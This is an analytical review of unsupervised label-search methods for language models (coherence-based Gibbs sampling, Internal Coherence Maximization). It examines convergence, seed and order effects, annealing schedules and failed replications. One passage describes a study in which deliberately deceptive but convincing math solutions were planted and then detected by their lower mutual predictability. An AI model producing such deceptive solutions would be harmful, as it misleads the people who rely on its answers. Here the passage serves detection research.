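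The result also depends on the chain rule, because the proof moves the redrawn example to the end of the order and assumes that the coherence stays the same. Qiu and colleagues argue that the algorithm reaches good labelings even where the rule holds only approximately. They may be right, but their theorem doesn't cover those cases. In the earlier example of statements A and B, the two labels match 90% of the time just after an update to B and 60% of the time just after an update to A, so the result of a run that alternates between them depends on which update it stops after. Updating in random order gives matching labels 75% of the time. The order of updates therefore affects the result however long the run, even though the starting labels no longer matter here.

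### How long a long run has to be

With ε = 0, a sampler that reaches the mayo pair can never leave, because each mayo answer makes the other certain. Qiu and colleagues note this. They also trace one step of a run that starts from mustard and ketchup and remark that it has not converged yet, but that run can never reach the mayo pair, because mayo has zero probability given any other sauce. The theorem doesn't apply when ε = 0, and where the sampler ends up depends on where it starts.

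With ε = 0.001, the theorem applies. At β = 1, an update leaves the mayo pair with probability 0.002/0.302, or 0.0066, so leaving takes about 151 updates on average. About half of these departures return directly to it, so reaching one of the four pairs without mayo takes about 300 updates.

Raising β concentrates the target distribution on the most coherent pair but makes the sampler much slower. The last column of the table gives the result of a simpler method, sampling an answer to the burger question first and then an answer to the fries question given the first, with the same β applied to each draw.

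| β | Mayo pair's share of the target | Average updates to leave the mayo pair | Mayo pair's share after a single pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 151 | 30% |
| 2 | 43% | 45,000 | 27% |
| 4 | 69% | 4 billion | 22% |

At β = 1, the mayo pair is the most probable single answer, but a converged sampler usually returns one of the four pairs without mayo because their combined probability under the target is about 70%. At β = 4, the mayo pair has a probability of 69%, so a converged sampler usually returns it instead.

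A run of a million updates at β = 4 won't show this preference. A run that starts at a random one of the nine pairs has a one in nine chance of starting at the mayo pair. Four times in nine, it starts at a pair with exactly one mayo answer and soon moves, with equal probability, to the mayo pair or to a pair with no mayo answer. About a third of such runs end at the mayo pair, not 69%. If each run instead starts from the most popular answer to each question considered separately, almost none end there.

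Qiu and colleagues prove that, if the chain rule holds, the single pass matches the target exactly at β = 1 for any number of examples, so repeated Gibbs updates are unnecessary in that case. At higher β, a single pass goes wrong because it sharpens the first choice before taking the second into account. Gibbs updates become useful there, but they are also slow at those values of β.

*A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods (2024)* warns that Gibbs samplers can converge slowly when the variables are strongly correlated. This is a concern for label search, which looks for labelings whose labels strongly predict one another. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a high β can make the search very slow. When they call their method tractable, they mean that each update takes little compute and that their own runs reached high coherence in a reasonable number of rounds.

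### Simultaneous and alternating updates

In debate, two copies of a language model argue for and against a proposition, each replying to the other. Qiu and colleagues treat this as Gibbs sampling with two questions, why the proposition is right and why it is wrong. They describe debate as an exact instance of coherence optimization and call it a "synchronous variant" of their algorithm. Whether the convergence theorem covers debate depends on what "synchronous" means.

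Suppose the burger and fries answers change at the same time, each drawn given the other's old value. The burger answer in round 2 then depends on the fries answer in round 1, which depends on the burger answer in round 0. The fries answer in round 2 depends on the burger answer in round 1, which depends on the fries answer in round 0. Each of these sequences is a valid alternating run, so each answer on its own appears with the right frequency. But the two answers in each round come from different sequences, which never affect each other.

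The pair's distribution therefore converges to the product of the separate probabilities. For mayo on both, this is about 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 rather than 0.3. With ε = 0.001, the sampler spends 42% of its time on pairs with exactly one mayo answer, which together have a true probability of 0.4%. With ε = 0, a run that starts with mayo on the burger and ketchup on the fries swaps the two sauces every round and never settles.

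*Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2011) relates updating all variables simultaneously to a valid sampler in models whose variables fall into two groups. Its slides recover two correct runs from a simultaneous one by separating its threads, and state that without this separation the results are correct only for single variables.

The problem disappears if the burger answer is updated first and the fries answer is then updated given the new burger answer. Each update leaves the target distribution unchanged, so alternating them does too, and long runs converge as the theorem guarantees.

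The appendix on debate in Qiu and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about whether the two sides update simultaneously or alternate. The pseudocode updates them simultaneously, since each side's new argument depends on the other side's argument from the previous round, but in the accompanying text each side responds to the other's latest message. The pseudocode also never draws the opponent's first argument, although the proponent's first reply requires it. Changing one index, so that the proponent answers the argument the opponent has just made, would fix the omission and make the updates alternate, which is probably what Qiu and colleagues intended.

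They add that the proof does not distinguish between the two schedules, which is wrong if one of them is simultaneous. Their claim about debate holds only if the debaters take turns rather than write at the same time. Their worked example with the sauces also redraws both answers from the old pair, although the algorithm it illustrates changes only one at a time.

The same problem can affect methods that relabel a whole dataset in parallel. *Big Learning with Bayesian Methods (2014)* notes that sampling every variable simultaneously may not converge to the correct distribution. For example, if "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" are both labeled True and each statement appears in the other's prompt, both labels may change to False in the next round and back to True in the round after that.

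In Gadetsky and colleagues' rounds, this would be rare, because each prompt holds only a small random sample of the dataset and their benchmarks aren't built from mirrored pairs. When a prompt holds many examples, the others will also often determine the label. Still, their rounds aren't guaranteed to converge to the theorem's distribution, even with unlimited time. In *Ensuring Rapid Mixing and Low Bias for Asynchronous Gibbs Sampling*, De Sa, Olukotun and Ré (2016) study updates that run in parallel without waiting for one another, and they name bias and the time a run needs to converge as the two main challenges.

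Qiu and colleagues use a parallel version in their experiments. Each round puts a random fraction γ of the examples in the prompt with their current answers, and redraws the others from that shared prompt. The answers in the prompt stay fixed for the round, so two labels cannot swap back and forth as above. But the other answers are redrawn independently of one another. With 100 examples and γ = 0.25, two related examples have a 56% chance of both being outside the prompt, compared with 2% at γ = 0.85. Qiu and colleagues expect the approximation to be good only when γ is close to 1.

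### The experiments on coherence

Their first experiment used coherence to detect false solutions rather than to search for labels. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to groups of about five related math problems, as well as deliberately wrong but convincing ones. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters then scored them. It gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities individually, but the honest solutions had higher PMI, meaning they made one another more predictable. This is encouraging, but it does not show that coherence itself would favor the honest solutions, because coherence adds PMI to the separate log probabilities, which favored the deceptive ones.

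For the search, Qiu and colleagues used Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on GSM8K, where the model wrote its own numerical answers. Each run had 100 questions and 40 rounds, with 100 seeds for each value of γ. In preliminary runs, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow set that was highly coherent but often wrong, and results varied much more between seeds. So they changed the sampler to give each new answer a 50% chance of coming from the initial prompt instead of the current one.

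The change reduced the collapses, but it also moved the method further from the setting the theorem covers. If the initial prompt contains the run's first answers, as the notation implies, those answers influence every later round, however long the run.

The paper reports two sets of results. The table shows average accuracy in percent, and "best round" is based on the highest accuracy each run reached.

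| γ | First set: last round | First set: best round | Second set: last round | Second set: new questions, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 35.6 | 45.9 | 44.9 | 38.1 |
| 0.45 | 33.6 | 41.6 | 45.1 | 40.2 |
| 0.65 | 31.9 | 38.4 | 42.5 | 39.7 |
| 0.85 | 27.7 | 34.6 | 40.4 | 40.0 |

Accuracy began at about 25% in the first set, 23% in the second, and 30% on new questions, so the search clearly helped. Qiu and colleagues say that both sets used the same setup, but they don't explain why the final accuracies differ by 9 to 13 points. In the first set, γ = 0.25 worked best, although it is the value furthest from true Gibbs sampling. On new questions, γ made little difference. The gains are therefore poor evidence that the theory explains why the method works.

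Qiu and colleagues recommend early stopping as a remedy for over-optimizing coherence. At γ = 0.25 in the second set, runs averaged 44.9% in the last round. Stopping every run at the round with the highest average would have raised this only to 45.7%. Runs averaged 56.2% in their individual best rounds, but nobody can pick those rounds without knowing the correct answers.

The spread between runs grew during the search. In the second set at γ = 0.25, the standard errors imply that the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was about 4 points at the start and 10 at the end. Drawing 100 questions at random would alone produce about 4 and 5. So by the end, answers within a run tended to be right or wrong together, as would happen if different runs had settled into different patterns. The experiment can't show how much of this is path dependence, because each seed also drew a different set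 of questions.

The direction of the search is easier to see in a smaller experiment. Qiu and colleagues ran 2,048 rounds of Gibbs sampling with Claude 3.5 Haiku on 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost their job. The emotional answers stayed much the same, while the scientific answers took on their style. Asked how photosynthesis works, the model eventually wrote of "biochemical becoming" and a "sacred invitation". They describe the setup as lightly cherry-picked, and two other setups gave less consistent results. Even so, the style that spread in this run started in only a quarter of the answers, so the most common style at the start need not be the one that spreads.

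## How do the seed, the order and the cooling schedule decide where a run ends?

In Qiu and colleagues' run on photosynthesis, the style of four emotional answers spread to the other twelve, because the model wrote each new answer with the existing ones in its prompt. ICM has similar feedback, since the labels in its prompt influence the ones it adds. The seed sets the first few labels by chance, and through this feedback they can influence the rest of the run.

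### How early labels confirm themselves

This invented example is far simpler than a real language model. Suppose the data are statements by politicians, and the label True could mark either the statements that are true (concept A) or the statements made by members of one party (concept B). The run begins with eight statements labeled by coin flips. The two concepts give the same label to four of them and opposite labels to the other four. The model assumes that someone has applied one of the concepts with 90% reliability.

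The four statements on which the concepts agree don't change the model's odds between them. Each of the other four labels fits only one concept and multiplies the odds of that concept by 0.9/0.1, or 9. If three labels fit B and one fits A, the A label cancels one of the B labels, and the remaining two favor B by 81 to 1. But the model's starting odds favor A, because the word "True" suggests truth more than party. The table shows which concept is ahead, and by how much, for three values of the starting odds.

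| Labels that fit B | Chance | A favored 20 to 1 | A favored 100 to 1 | A favored 10,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 1 in 16 | B, 328 to 1 | B, 66 to 1 | A, 1.5 to 1 |
| 3 of 4 | 4 in 16 | B, 4 to 1 | A, 1.2 to 1 | A, 123 to 1 |
| 2 of 4 | 6 in 16 | A, 20 to 1 | A, 100 to 1 | A, 10,000 to 1 |
| 1 or 0 of 4 | 5 in 16 | A | A | A |

If the model favors A over B by 20 to 1, the coin flips still lead to B in 5 of 16 cases, or 31%. At 100 to 1 they lead to B in 1 of 16 cases, and at 10,000 to 1 in none. The seed therefore matters when the two concepts are close in salience, and a preference of 20 to 1 can be close enough.

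Suppose A began a run 20 to 1 ahead, but three of the four labels fit B, so B now leads by 4 to 1. If ICM rechecked one of those three labels, it would propose reversing it, because the other labels favor B by only 9 to 1, which is not enough to overcome the initial preference for A. But if ICM first draws a new statement on which the concepts disagree, the model gives B's label a probability of 74%, so ICM adds that label and B's lead grows to 36 to 1. After that one guess by the model, ICM would keep any of the three accidental labels it rechecked, because the remaining labels would favor B by 4 to 1 even after allowing for the initial preference. A second such guess raises B's lead to 328 to 1, although no new evidence for B has come from outside the model.

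The start would still affect the outcome if the search drew new labels from the model's probabilities instead of always taking the most probable one. In the same calculation, a search that labeled each new statement this way and never revised a label would end at B in 28% of runs at 20 to 1, 18% at 100 to 1, and 3% at 10,000 to 1. The last two figures are higher than ICM's because random draws sometimes turn a narrow lead for A into a win for B. Taking the most probable label makes the rest of the run more predictable once the start is fixed, but then even a narrow lead always decides the outcome.

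The assumed reliability of the labels matters as much as the initial preference. At 70% reliability, each label multiplies the odds by only 2.3, so four labels reverse a 20-to-1 preference only if all of them fit B. At 99%, four labels that fit B reverse a 10,000-to-1 preference. A model that treats the labels in its prompt as noisy is therefore harder to mislead with a bad start.

### Starting from correct, random and wrong labels

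Wen and colleagues tested how much the starting labels matter on TruthfulQA, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They started runs from golden labels, random labels (their usual setting), and labels that were all wrong, then measured how accurately the model answered test questions when prompted with the labels ICM had produced. Random starts gave about the same average accuracy as golden ones, with slightly more variation between runs. All-wrong starts lowered accuracy moderately.

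This is good evidence that ICM can recover from a few bad labels. When eight labels are assigned at random between two equally common answers, six or more are wrong in about one run in seven, and all eight are wrong in one run in 256. If such starts usually ruined a run, the failures would have appeared in the results for the random condition.

The recovery also suggests that Llama gives much less weight to the labels in its prompt than the model in the calculation does. Eight wrong labels that all fit the reverse of truth would favor the reversal by 43 million to 1 if each were treated as 90% reliable, and the run would recover only if the model's preference for truth were stronger than that. At 60% reliability, a preference of 26 to 1 would be enough.

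Experiments with random labels support this reading. Shrivastava and colleagues put a few randomly labeled examples in a model's prompt and tested it on new ones. On Alpaca, a single such example brought accuracy within one percentage point of that with correct labels. Four of them raised accuracy by about 10 points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA, compared with no examples. The examples evidently show the model the task and the answer format, even when their labels are uninformative. Correct labels still helped on GSM8K, where accuracy rose to about 68% with sixteen correctly labeled examples but stayed at about 61% with randomly labeled ones. These are averages, however, so two random starts could yield the same accuracy but different mistakes.

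The test on TruthfulQA is limited because its grouping rule, which relies on golden labels, may correct wrong starting labels that would last longer on a dataset without such groups. The test also measured only accuracy and did not compare the labelings. Wrong labels also have to compete with the ordinary meaning of "True", whereas labels chosen to fit another natural concept, such as party, might be harder to dislodge.

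Wen and colleagues found that ICM is less robust when every example starts with a random or zero-shot label. The two-concept calculation suggests why random labels are more harmful in large numbers. They don't cancel exactly, and the absolute size of the typical imbalance grows with their number. With 64 starting labels, 32 of them on statements where the concepts disagree, the imbalance outweighs a 10,000-to-1 preference against B in 19% of starts, compared with none when there are eight starting labels.

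Zero-shot answers are probably a problem because their errors tend to lean the same way. If the model tends to answer True when it has no examples, hundreds of its answers are strong evidence for labeling almost everything True. But zero-shot answers do not trap every method. Shrivastava and colleagues' bootstrapping begins with them, and replacing them with predictions from randomly labeled prompts made little difference. Bootstrapping samples equal numbers of True and False predictions for its prompts and labels a fresh subset of the data each time. The relabeling in rounds by Gadetsky and colleagues at EPFL also starts from zero-shot answers. In both methods, a bad label appears in only some prompts, and a new prediction soon replaces it. ICM puts every current label in the prompt and reconsiders them one at a time, so a bad start can persist more easily.

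Wen and colleagues report nearly random performance when ICM starts with no labels (K = 0), but their pseudocode implies that only the first example would have to be labeled zero-shot, since the second would already have a labeled example in its prompt. Given how much one randomly labeled example helped on Alpaca, a run that started with no labels ought to improve quickly there. They give no figures for K = 0, so they may be describing zero-shot prompting rather than the results of complete runs.

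Random labels usually help, but Shrivastava and colleagues found that on author gender, the blog-post task, random labels made the model significantly worse than no examples. One round of bootstrapping was still enough to match the accuracy of golden labels, so even a harmful start need not determine the result.

### What happens without the consistency rule

The two-concept calculation also describes how a run becomes degenerate. Suppose concept B is now "label everything True" and four of the eight starting examples are really true. B and truth then disagree on the four false ones. If the coin flips label at least three of those four True, and the model favors truth by 20 to 1 or less, the run moves towards labeling everything True, and each further True label makes the next one more likely.

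Logical consistency can keep a run from ending with every statement labeled True. Exactly one statement in a mirrored pair must be True, so labeling everything True fits one label and misses the other, while the true labeling can fit both. At 90% reliability, each pair favors the true labeling by 9 to 1. With ten pairs, labeling everything True has almost no chance, whatever the coin flips were.

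When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rule, results on TruthfulQA were only moderately worse, because runs rarely collapsed to a single label. On Alpaca, runs almost always collapsed. Wen and colleagues say that removing consistency often leaves the best achievable accuracy unchanged but increases the variance. Some seeds still reach good labels without the rule, and the rule mainly reduces the number that fail.

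Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability contributes most to ICM's success. A commenter on their forum post, who had been replicating the work, thought that consistency was a much larger factor. Experiments by Shrivastava and colleagues give the commenter some support. They made the model's zero-shot answers consistent and fine-tuned it on them, without searching for predictable labels. The result almost matched fine-tuning on golden labels on Alpaca and GSM8K, but not on TruthfulQA.

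The two views are compatible if predictability determines how good the best labelings are and consistency determines how many runs reach one of them. For anyone who can do only one run, consistency matters as much as predictability.

On GSM8K, the rule as written also does not stop a run from collapsing to all False labels. Two different answers to a problem cannot both be True, but they can both be False, so a labeling that marks every solution False contains no contradictions. It is also as repetitive as one that marks every solution True. Alpaca has the same problem if the rule only forbids marking both statements in a mirrored pair True. Shrivastava and colleagues avoided it there by always marking one statement True and the other False.

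### Which example comes next

The seed also decides which example ICM considers at each step after the start. In the earlier run, A began 20 to 1 ahead and three of the four informative starting labels fit B. If the dataset has 128 statements and the concepts disagree on half of them, the choice of concept matters for 60 of the unlabeled statements.

If ICM draws one of those 60 first, it adds B's label, the score rises by 90 points, and the run moves toward B. If it first draws one of the three starting labels that fit B, it proposes to reverse that label. The reversal lowers the score by about 5 points, so the search accepts it 60% of the time at the first iteration and 19% of the time at the tenth. An accepted reversal leaves two labels on each side, which restores A's lead of 20 to 1, and the run moves toward A. The same eight starting labels can therefore lead to either concept, depending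 on the next draw and the temperature at that point.

Under even sampling, the starting labels usually decide where the run ends in this example. Of the 64 statements that matter, only three lead towards A when drawn first. Order has more influence in small datasets, where a search returns to its starting labels sooner, and when the two concepts are nearly tied. If A begins 100 to 1 ahead and three labels fit B, A's lead shrinks to 100 to 81. One more label fitting B would put B ahead by 7 to 1, while one more fitting A would extend A's lead to 11 to 1. A single statement whose wording pulls the model strongly towards one label could then decide the result if the search drew it early.

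ICM corrects its starting labels later because it gives priority to logically related examples. With eight labeled examples from eight mirrored pairs, the next draw has a 6% chance of revisiting one of the eight under even sampling, but less than a 1% chance when their mirror images have 100 times the usual weight. The search therefore adds mirror images for several steps first.

Those additions can also make the starting labels look better supported than they are. The mirror image of a comparison contains no new judgement, because its label follows from the original's. If the model treats the two as separate evidence, each starting label counts twice. Three labels for B against one for A would then favor B by 6,561 to 1 instead of 81 to 1. With A favored by 100 to 1 at the outset, the share of starts that tip to B would rise from 1 in 16 to 5 in 16. One could measure how strongly real models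 double-count by adding the mirror images to a prompt and checking how much the predictions for unrelated examples change.

The search can recheck early mistakes. At 2.0 iterations per label on Alpaca, labeling 128 examples takes 256 iterations. If every example were equally likely to be drawn, a given starting label would have an 87% chance of being drawn again, so about one of the eight starting labels would never be rechecked. On GSM8K, with 3.9 iterations per label, the chance of never being rechecked would be only 2%. The priority rule reduces the number of these checks, while the repair step adds some. But a later check is not independent of the original mistake, because the model's prompt is by then full of labels that the mistake helped to produce.

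Processing order can have a large effect when early items become reference points for later ones. *Random Indexing for Image Change Detection* (2026) shows this outside language models, with a clustering method that finds what has changed between two images. The method visits pixels in random order, and the first pixel visited in each neighborhood becomes the prototype for similar pixels. Changing only the order moved the AUC (a measure of accuracy on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1) between 0.736 and 0.943 over ten runs on one dataset, and between 0.870 and 0.956 on another. Order caused more variation than anything else the paper examined, so its main results are averages over several orders. ICM can revise its early labels, so these figures don't estimate the effect in ICM, but they show that an average can look plausible even when a few runs are very poor.

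### The order of examples inside the prompt

Mutual predictability treats the labeled examples as a set, but a prompt has to list them in some order, which ICM's pseudocode doesn't specify. If a model relies more on the last few examples than on the first, adding new examples at the end of the prompt would gradually weaken the influence of the starting labels. Shuffling the prompt at each step would still sometimes put those labels near the end.

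Prompt order can also make the acceptance test noisy. Suppose the set has 100 labels, and reordering the prompt changes each label's probability by about 1%, at random and independently. The changes mostly cancel, but their sum has a standard deviation of 0.1, which becomes 5 points after multiplication by α = 50. At the hundredth iteration, the search always accepts a gain of 5 points and accepts a loss of 5 points 6% of the time. So a new label that makes no real difference to the score could be almost certain to enter under one order and unlikely to under another.

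If the changes were correlated, for example because one order made the model more confident about everything, they would not cancel, and the total could shift by as much as 50 points. Averaging each probability over several orders would reduce the noise but require running the model several times as often. A check that takes less compute is to score one finished labeling under several random orders. If the spread of those scores is larger than the score differences the search acted on, many of its decisions depended partly on prompt order.

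### What the cooling schedule does

Simulated annealing comes from a 1983 paper by Scott Kirkpatrick, Daniel Gelatt and Mario Vecchi, *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*. They drew on the physics of cooling, in which a melt that cools slowly can settle into an orderly crystal, while one that cools too fast freezes into a disordered state. They applied the method to laying out computer circuits and to the traveling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest route through a set of cities.

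The table gives the chance of accepting three sizes of loss in mutual predictability under ICM's published schedule, at α = 50 and if the score adds the log probabilities. Losses are in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. A loss of 0.1 nats means that the product of all the label probabilities falls by about 10%.

| Iteration | Temperature | Loss of 0.02 nats | Loss of 0.1 nats | Loss of 0.5 nats |
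|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 61% | 8% |
| 10 | 3.0 | 72% | 19% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 1.8 | 57% | 6% | 1 in a million |
| 500 | 1.4 | 49% | 3% | 1 in 60 million |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 36% | 0.6% | 1 in 100 billion |

By the hundredth iteration, the search is close to greedy. It still accepts tiny losses, but it almost never accepts a loss of half a nat, such as one label falling in probability from 0.8 to about 0.5. A run that labels 128 examples takes about 250 to 500 iterations, so the search is close to greedy for most of the run.

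ICM is most willing to accept a worse labeling in the first ten iterations, when it has the least evidence about which labeling is better. The prompt has the fewest labels then, and each one has the most influence. In ordinary annealing, accepting worse states early does little harm because the search has time to undo those moves while the temperature is still high. Here the temperature drops by 70% before ICM has labeled more than about eighteen examples.

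If the working code averages the log probabilities instead, the search is far from greedy. With 100 labels at the hundredth iteration, it would accept 97% of changes that lose 0.1 nats in total, and 6% of those that lose 10 nats.

Settings also vary between implementations. *Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM)* (codelion, 2025) documents an independent version whose defaults are α = 100, a starting temperature of 3, and twenty starting examples. If this version adds the log probabilities, it accepts a loss of 0.1 nats only 4% of the time at the first iteration. An example configuration in the documentation uses α = 30 and a starting temperature of 15, which would raise that figure to 82%. In the two-concept calculation, using twenty random starting labels instead of eight, half of them informative, would also raise the share of runs that tip to B at 100 to 1 from 6% to 17%.

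The default seed in this version is always 42, which makes results easier to reproduce. But two runs with default settings use the same random numbers and should return much the same labels, so their agreement would not be evidence that the data determine those labels. Testing for path dependence requires changing the seed.

### What slow cooling can guarantee

In *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* (1988), Bruce Hajek proved how slowly simulated annealing must cool for the probability that it is at a best solution to approach 1. The required rate depends on the depth of the traps, which are local optima that are not best solutions. A trap's depth is the smallest drop in score that the search must accept to get from there to a better solution. If the temperature at step n is c/log(n + 1), the probability approaches 1 if and only if c is at least the depth of the deepest trap.

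Under log cooling, the search accepts a loss of depth d at step n with a probability of about n^(−d/c). If d is no larger than c, these probabilities add up to infinity over an endless run, so the search keeps getting opportunities to escape the trap. If d is larger, they add up to a finite number, and the search may stay in the trap forever.

After many steps, ICM's schedule behaves like 10.1/log n. A trap 10.1 points deep is 0.2 nats deep at α = 50 and would be 0.5 nats deep at α = 20. For traps deeper than 10.1 points, most of the chance of escape comes at the very beginning. If a search at α = 50 could accept a loss of 0.5 nats at every step of an infinite run, it would have only an 11% chance of ever doing so, and three quarters of that chance would come at the first step.

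TFTF, the reversed labeling in the harmlessness example, is in a trap 4.2 nats deep. The schedule would need a starting temperature of about 208, instead of 10, to cover a trap that deep. Averaging over 100 labels would also raise the limit on the total depth the schedule covers, from 0.2 nats to about 20.

The theorem would not apply to ICM even at a suitable temperature, because ICM's score changes as the labeled set grows and ICM never proposes some of the flips that could lead out of a trap. The theorem also requires that whenever the search can get from one solution to another, it can return without a deeper drop in score than on the way there. This is impossible when the search cannot remove an example it has added. To get the guarantee, a search would have to start from a complete labeling and propose random flips, but it would then have the long escape times of Gibbs sampling at low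 temperature.

The guarantee also applies only to infinitely long runs. Repeating runs of a few hundred steps with the same starting labels and different schedules would show how much cooling affects ICM's labels in practice. Wen and colleagues' ablations don't test this, because they vary the starting labels and the consistency rule but not the schedule.

*Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (Wang, 2026) isolates the effect of noise more clearly, though on a different problem. Wang had language models choose roles for 81 points on a grid, one point at a time. Each point has six neighbors and takes one of three roles, and two neighbors with the same role count as a conflict. A model deciding for a point saw only that point and its neighbors, and could roll a die with weights it chose. All four models began from the same arrangement and updated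 the points in the same order.

Three of the models settled into local optima, with 17, 17 and 22 conflicts left after 40 rounds. Claude Opus 5.5 used the die to occasionally accept an extra conflict. It reached an arrangement with no conflicts in round 22, and in round 34 from a second starting arrangement. When Wang tested it at one local optimum, it left in 21 of 96 trials with the die and in none without it. Telling the models to act as if they were at a given temperature didn't help, because they kept choosing the most probable option, including two that had calculated the right probabilities.

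Claude could see that the arrangement was finished once no conflicts remained, so it stopped rolling then and needed no cooling schedule. A label search could do something similar by adding noise around examples that still contradict one another. It would be harder to know when to stop, because a labeling with no contradictions may still be TFTF.

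## Do repeated runs and outside replications agree?

The most direct test of path dependence is to run the same search from several seeds and count how many examples get the same label every time. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published count for ICM. The available evidence is less direct. Wen and colleagues report how much accuracy varied over three runs, another team tried and failed to rerun their code, and several groups have since used ICM on other data. Average accuracy is often good, but it is weak evidence of whether two searches find the same labels.

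### The original three runs

Wen and colleagues report spreads of 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points across runs on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Alpaca for models trained on ICM's labels. They do not say whether each run repeated the label search, which is necessary to measure path dependence, or only retrained the model on the same labels.

The typical spread is about 0.7 points with or without ICM's search, so either Wen and colleagues did not repeat the search or repeating it added little variation in accuracy. They must have repeated it in their separate test of starting labels, where random starts gave slightly more variation than golden ones.

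Even three complete searches would be weak evidence. If accuracy follows a normal distribution, an observed standard deviation of 0.8 points over three runs gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 5 points for the true standard deviation. Three searches could also easily miss a rare failure. If one search in five collapsed, about half of all sets of three would contain no collapse.

Runs with similar accuracy can also differ widely in their labels. If two models each judged 77% of the 2,971 GSM8K test examples correctly but made their mistakes independently, they would disagree on 35% of the examples. Yet the accuracy of such models would vary by only about 0.8 points from run to run, the spread that Wen and colleagues report.

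Pooling may have reduced the spread further. The full Alpaca training set is too long for one prompt, so its labels may have come from a dozen or more separate searches. If each search had its own random start, many of their errors would average out, and the accuracy of the pooled labels would vary a little more than a quarter as much as the accuracy of labels from a single search. Someone who labels one small dataset with one search would face the full variation.

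### Other checks by the original team

Wen and colleagues were skeptical at first because their results were so close to those from training on the real labels. They reran the experiment several times on different datasets. They also copied the data into a new file without the labels and ran ICM on that file. One coauthor replicated the findings on the base model behind Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a different codebase.

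The independent code is good evidence against a simple programming error. The label-free file guards against accidentally training on the answers, but for TruthfulQA it could still contain information from the labels, because the consistency rule groups answers by their golden labels and the file may have kept those groups. None of the three checks compares the labels from two searches on the same data.

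"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" changed its claim about a chatbot trained without human labels between versions. The June 2025 version reported that a reward model trained with ICM scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models rank replies, against 72.2% for one trained on human labels. Each reward model was then used to train a chatbot from the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model. The ICM chatbot won 60% of their head-to-head comparisons, judged by another Anthropic reward model. ICM labeled only 6,000 of the nearly 400,000 training examples, and a first reward model trained on those 6,000 labeled the rest.

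The January 2026 revision uses Claude 4 Sonnet and reports that the ICM chatbot matched its human-supervised counterpart on average. Wen and colleagues' summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog still has the earlier claim that the ICM chatbot does better.

The revision changed the model, the data and the labeling algorithm, so it is not a failed repeat of the first experiment. With 5,000 training examples, ICM still slightly beat human labels when the reward model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, but human labels did better when it was Claude 4 Sonnet. Much of the difference came from two hard parts of RewardBench, where the reward model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66% and most others did little better than guessing. Whether ICM beats human supervision therefore depends on the model and on how many human labels are available.

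### The rerun that failed

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues reported that they could not reproduce ICM's results on Alpaca or author gender. They used the released code, with hyperparameters that Wen and colleagues confirmed were those used for the published results. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labeled all 256 examples. On author gender, accuracy reached about 65% and gradually fell to about 60%. Other researchers they spoke to had similar problems.

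These figures are not directly comparable to the published accuracies, because they measure the labels themselves rather than models trained on the labels. The gender result is still poor, since Shrivastava and colleagues found that the same model scored about 75% when they asked it the question with no examples.

The Alpaca run probably did more than add bad labels to good ones. Suppose accuracy peaked at 75% when the search had labeled 128 examples. If it had then labeled the other 128 at random, accuracy would have fallen only to about 62%. To reach 46%, it would have had to get all but 22 of the new labels wrong or change many of the old ones. The result also doesn't look like a clean reversal, because reversing labels that are 75% correct gives 25%. An accuracy of 46% is about what one would expect from uninformative labels, such as the same label for every example.

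The usual remedy for a run that improves and then deteriorates is early stopping, which means checking accuracy on a small set of labeled examples during the run and keeping the best version. Shrivastava and colleagues reject this because an unsupervised method can't assume that a good labeled set exists. Picking the peak afterward would also exaggerate ICM's performance, especially because accuracy was high only briefly.

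ICM's own score is a poor substitute for labeled examples. If the score is a sum of log probabilities, as in the formula, no labeled set can score above zero, the score of the empty set, so choosing the stopping point with the highest score would favor stopping almost immediately. Dividing the score by the number of labels would fix that but would favor a run that gave every example the same label.

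The cause of the failure is still unclear. It may have been an unlucky seed, though similar trouble elsewhere makes that less likely to be the full explanation. Prompt length may also matter. Wen and colleagues report iteration counts for sets of 128 examples, and a batch of 256 is larger than the 160 or so Alpaca examples they could fit into a prompt. A difference in software, or in some step the paper doesn't describe, could also be the cause.

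Shrivastava and colleagues report only accuracy. Plotting ICM's score alongside it would help explain why accuracy fell. If the score rose, the objective favored the worse labels, and a better search would lower accuracy further. If the score fell too, the search was accepting changes it should have rejected.

### A space at the end of the prompt

Shrivastava and colleagues found a small flaw in the released code's prompts, which ended with a space. Llama models usually represent a word and the space before it as one token, so in their training text a separate space token is rarely followed by a word and more often by a number. Given "The capital of France is", the model continued with "Paris", but when the prompt had an extra space at the end, it continued with a distance from Spain.

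In the labeling prompts, the extra space likewise made numbers the most likely continuations. The model still gave "True" and "False" some probability, so ICM could compare them, but both were unlikely continuations. Removing the space improved accuracy slightly when the prompt contained no examples and more when it contained randomly labeled ones.

This flaw can't by itself explain the failed rerun, because Wen and colleagues' experiments used the same format, but it does make ICM harder to compare with other methods. Shrivastava and colleagues tested their own methods with the corrected prompt but took ICM's accuracy from the original paper, because they couldn't get ICM to work. ICM might have done better without the space.

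Such differences can be as large as the effects under study. On author gender, Wen and colleagues report about 65% for the model with no examples and about 80% with many golden ones. Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% and 78%, which leaves room for an improvement of three points instead of fifteen. They suspect that the prompt format explains part of the discrepancy but are not sure.

### The cost of running ICM many times

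Repeating the search would help distinguish bad luck from a reliable failure, but each ICM search takes a lot of compute because every step runs the model once for each labeled example. Growing the set from one label to 256 takes about 33,000 model runs even if the search accepts every label on the first try, and about 66,000 at Alpaca's average of two iterations per label.

Doubling the dataset quadruples the number of runs. The prompts also get longer, so the total text grows about eightfold unless the code can reuse earlier computations.

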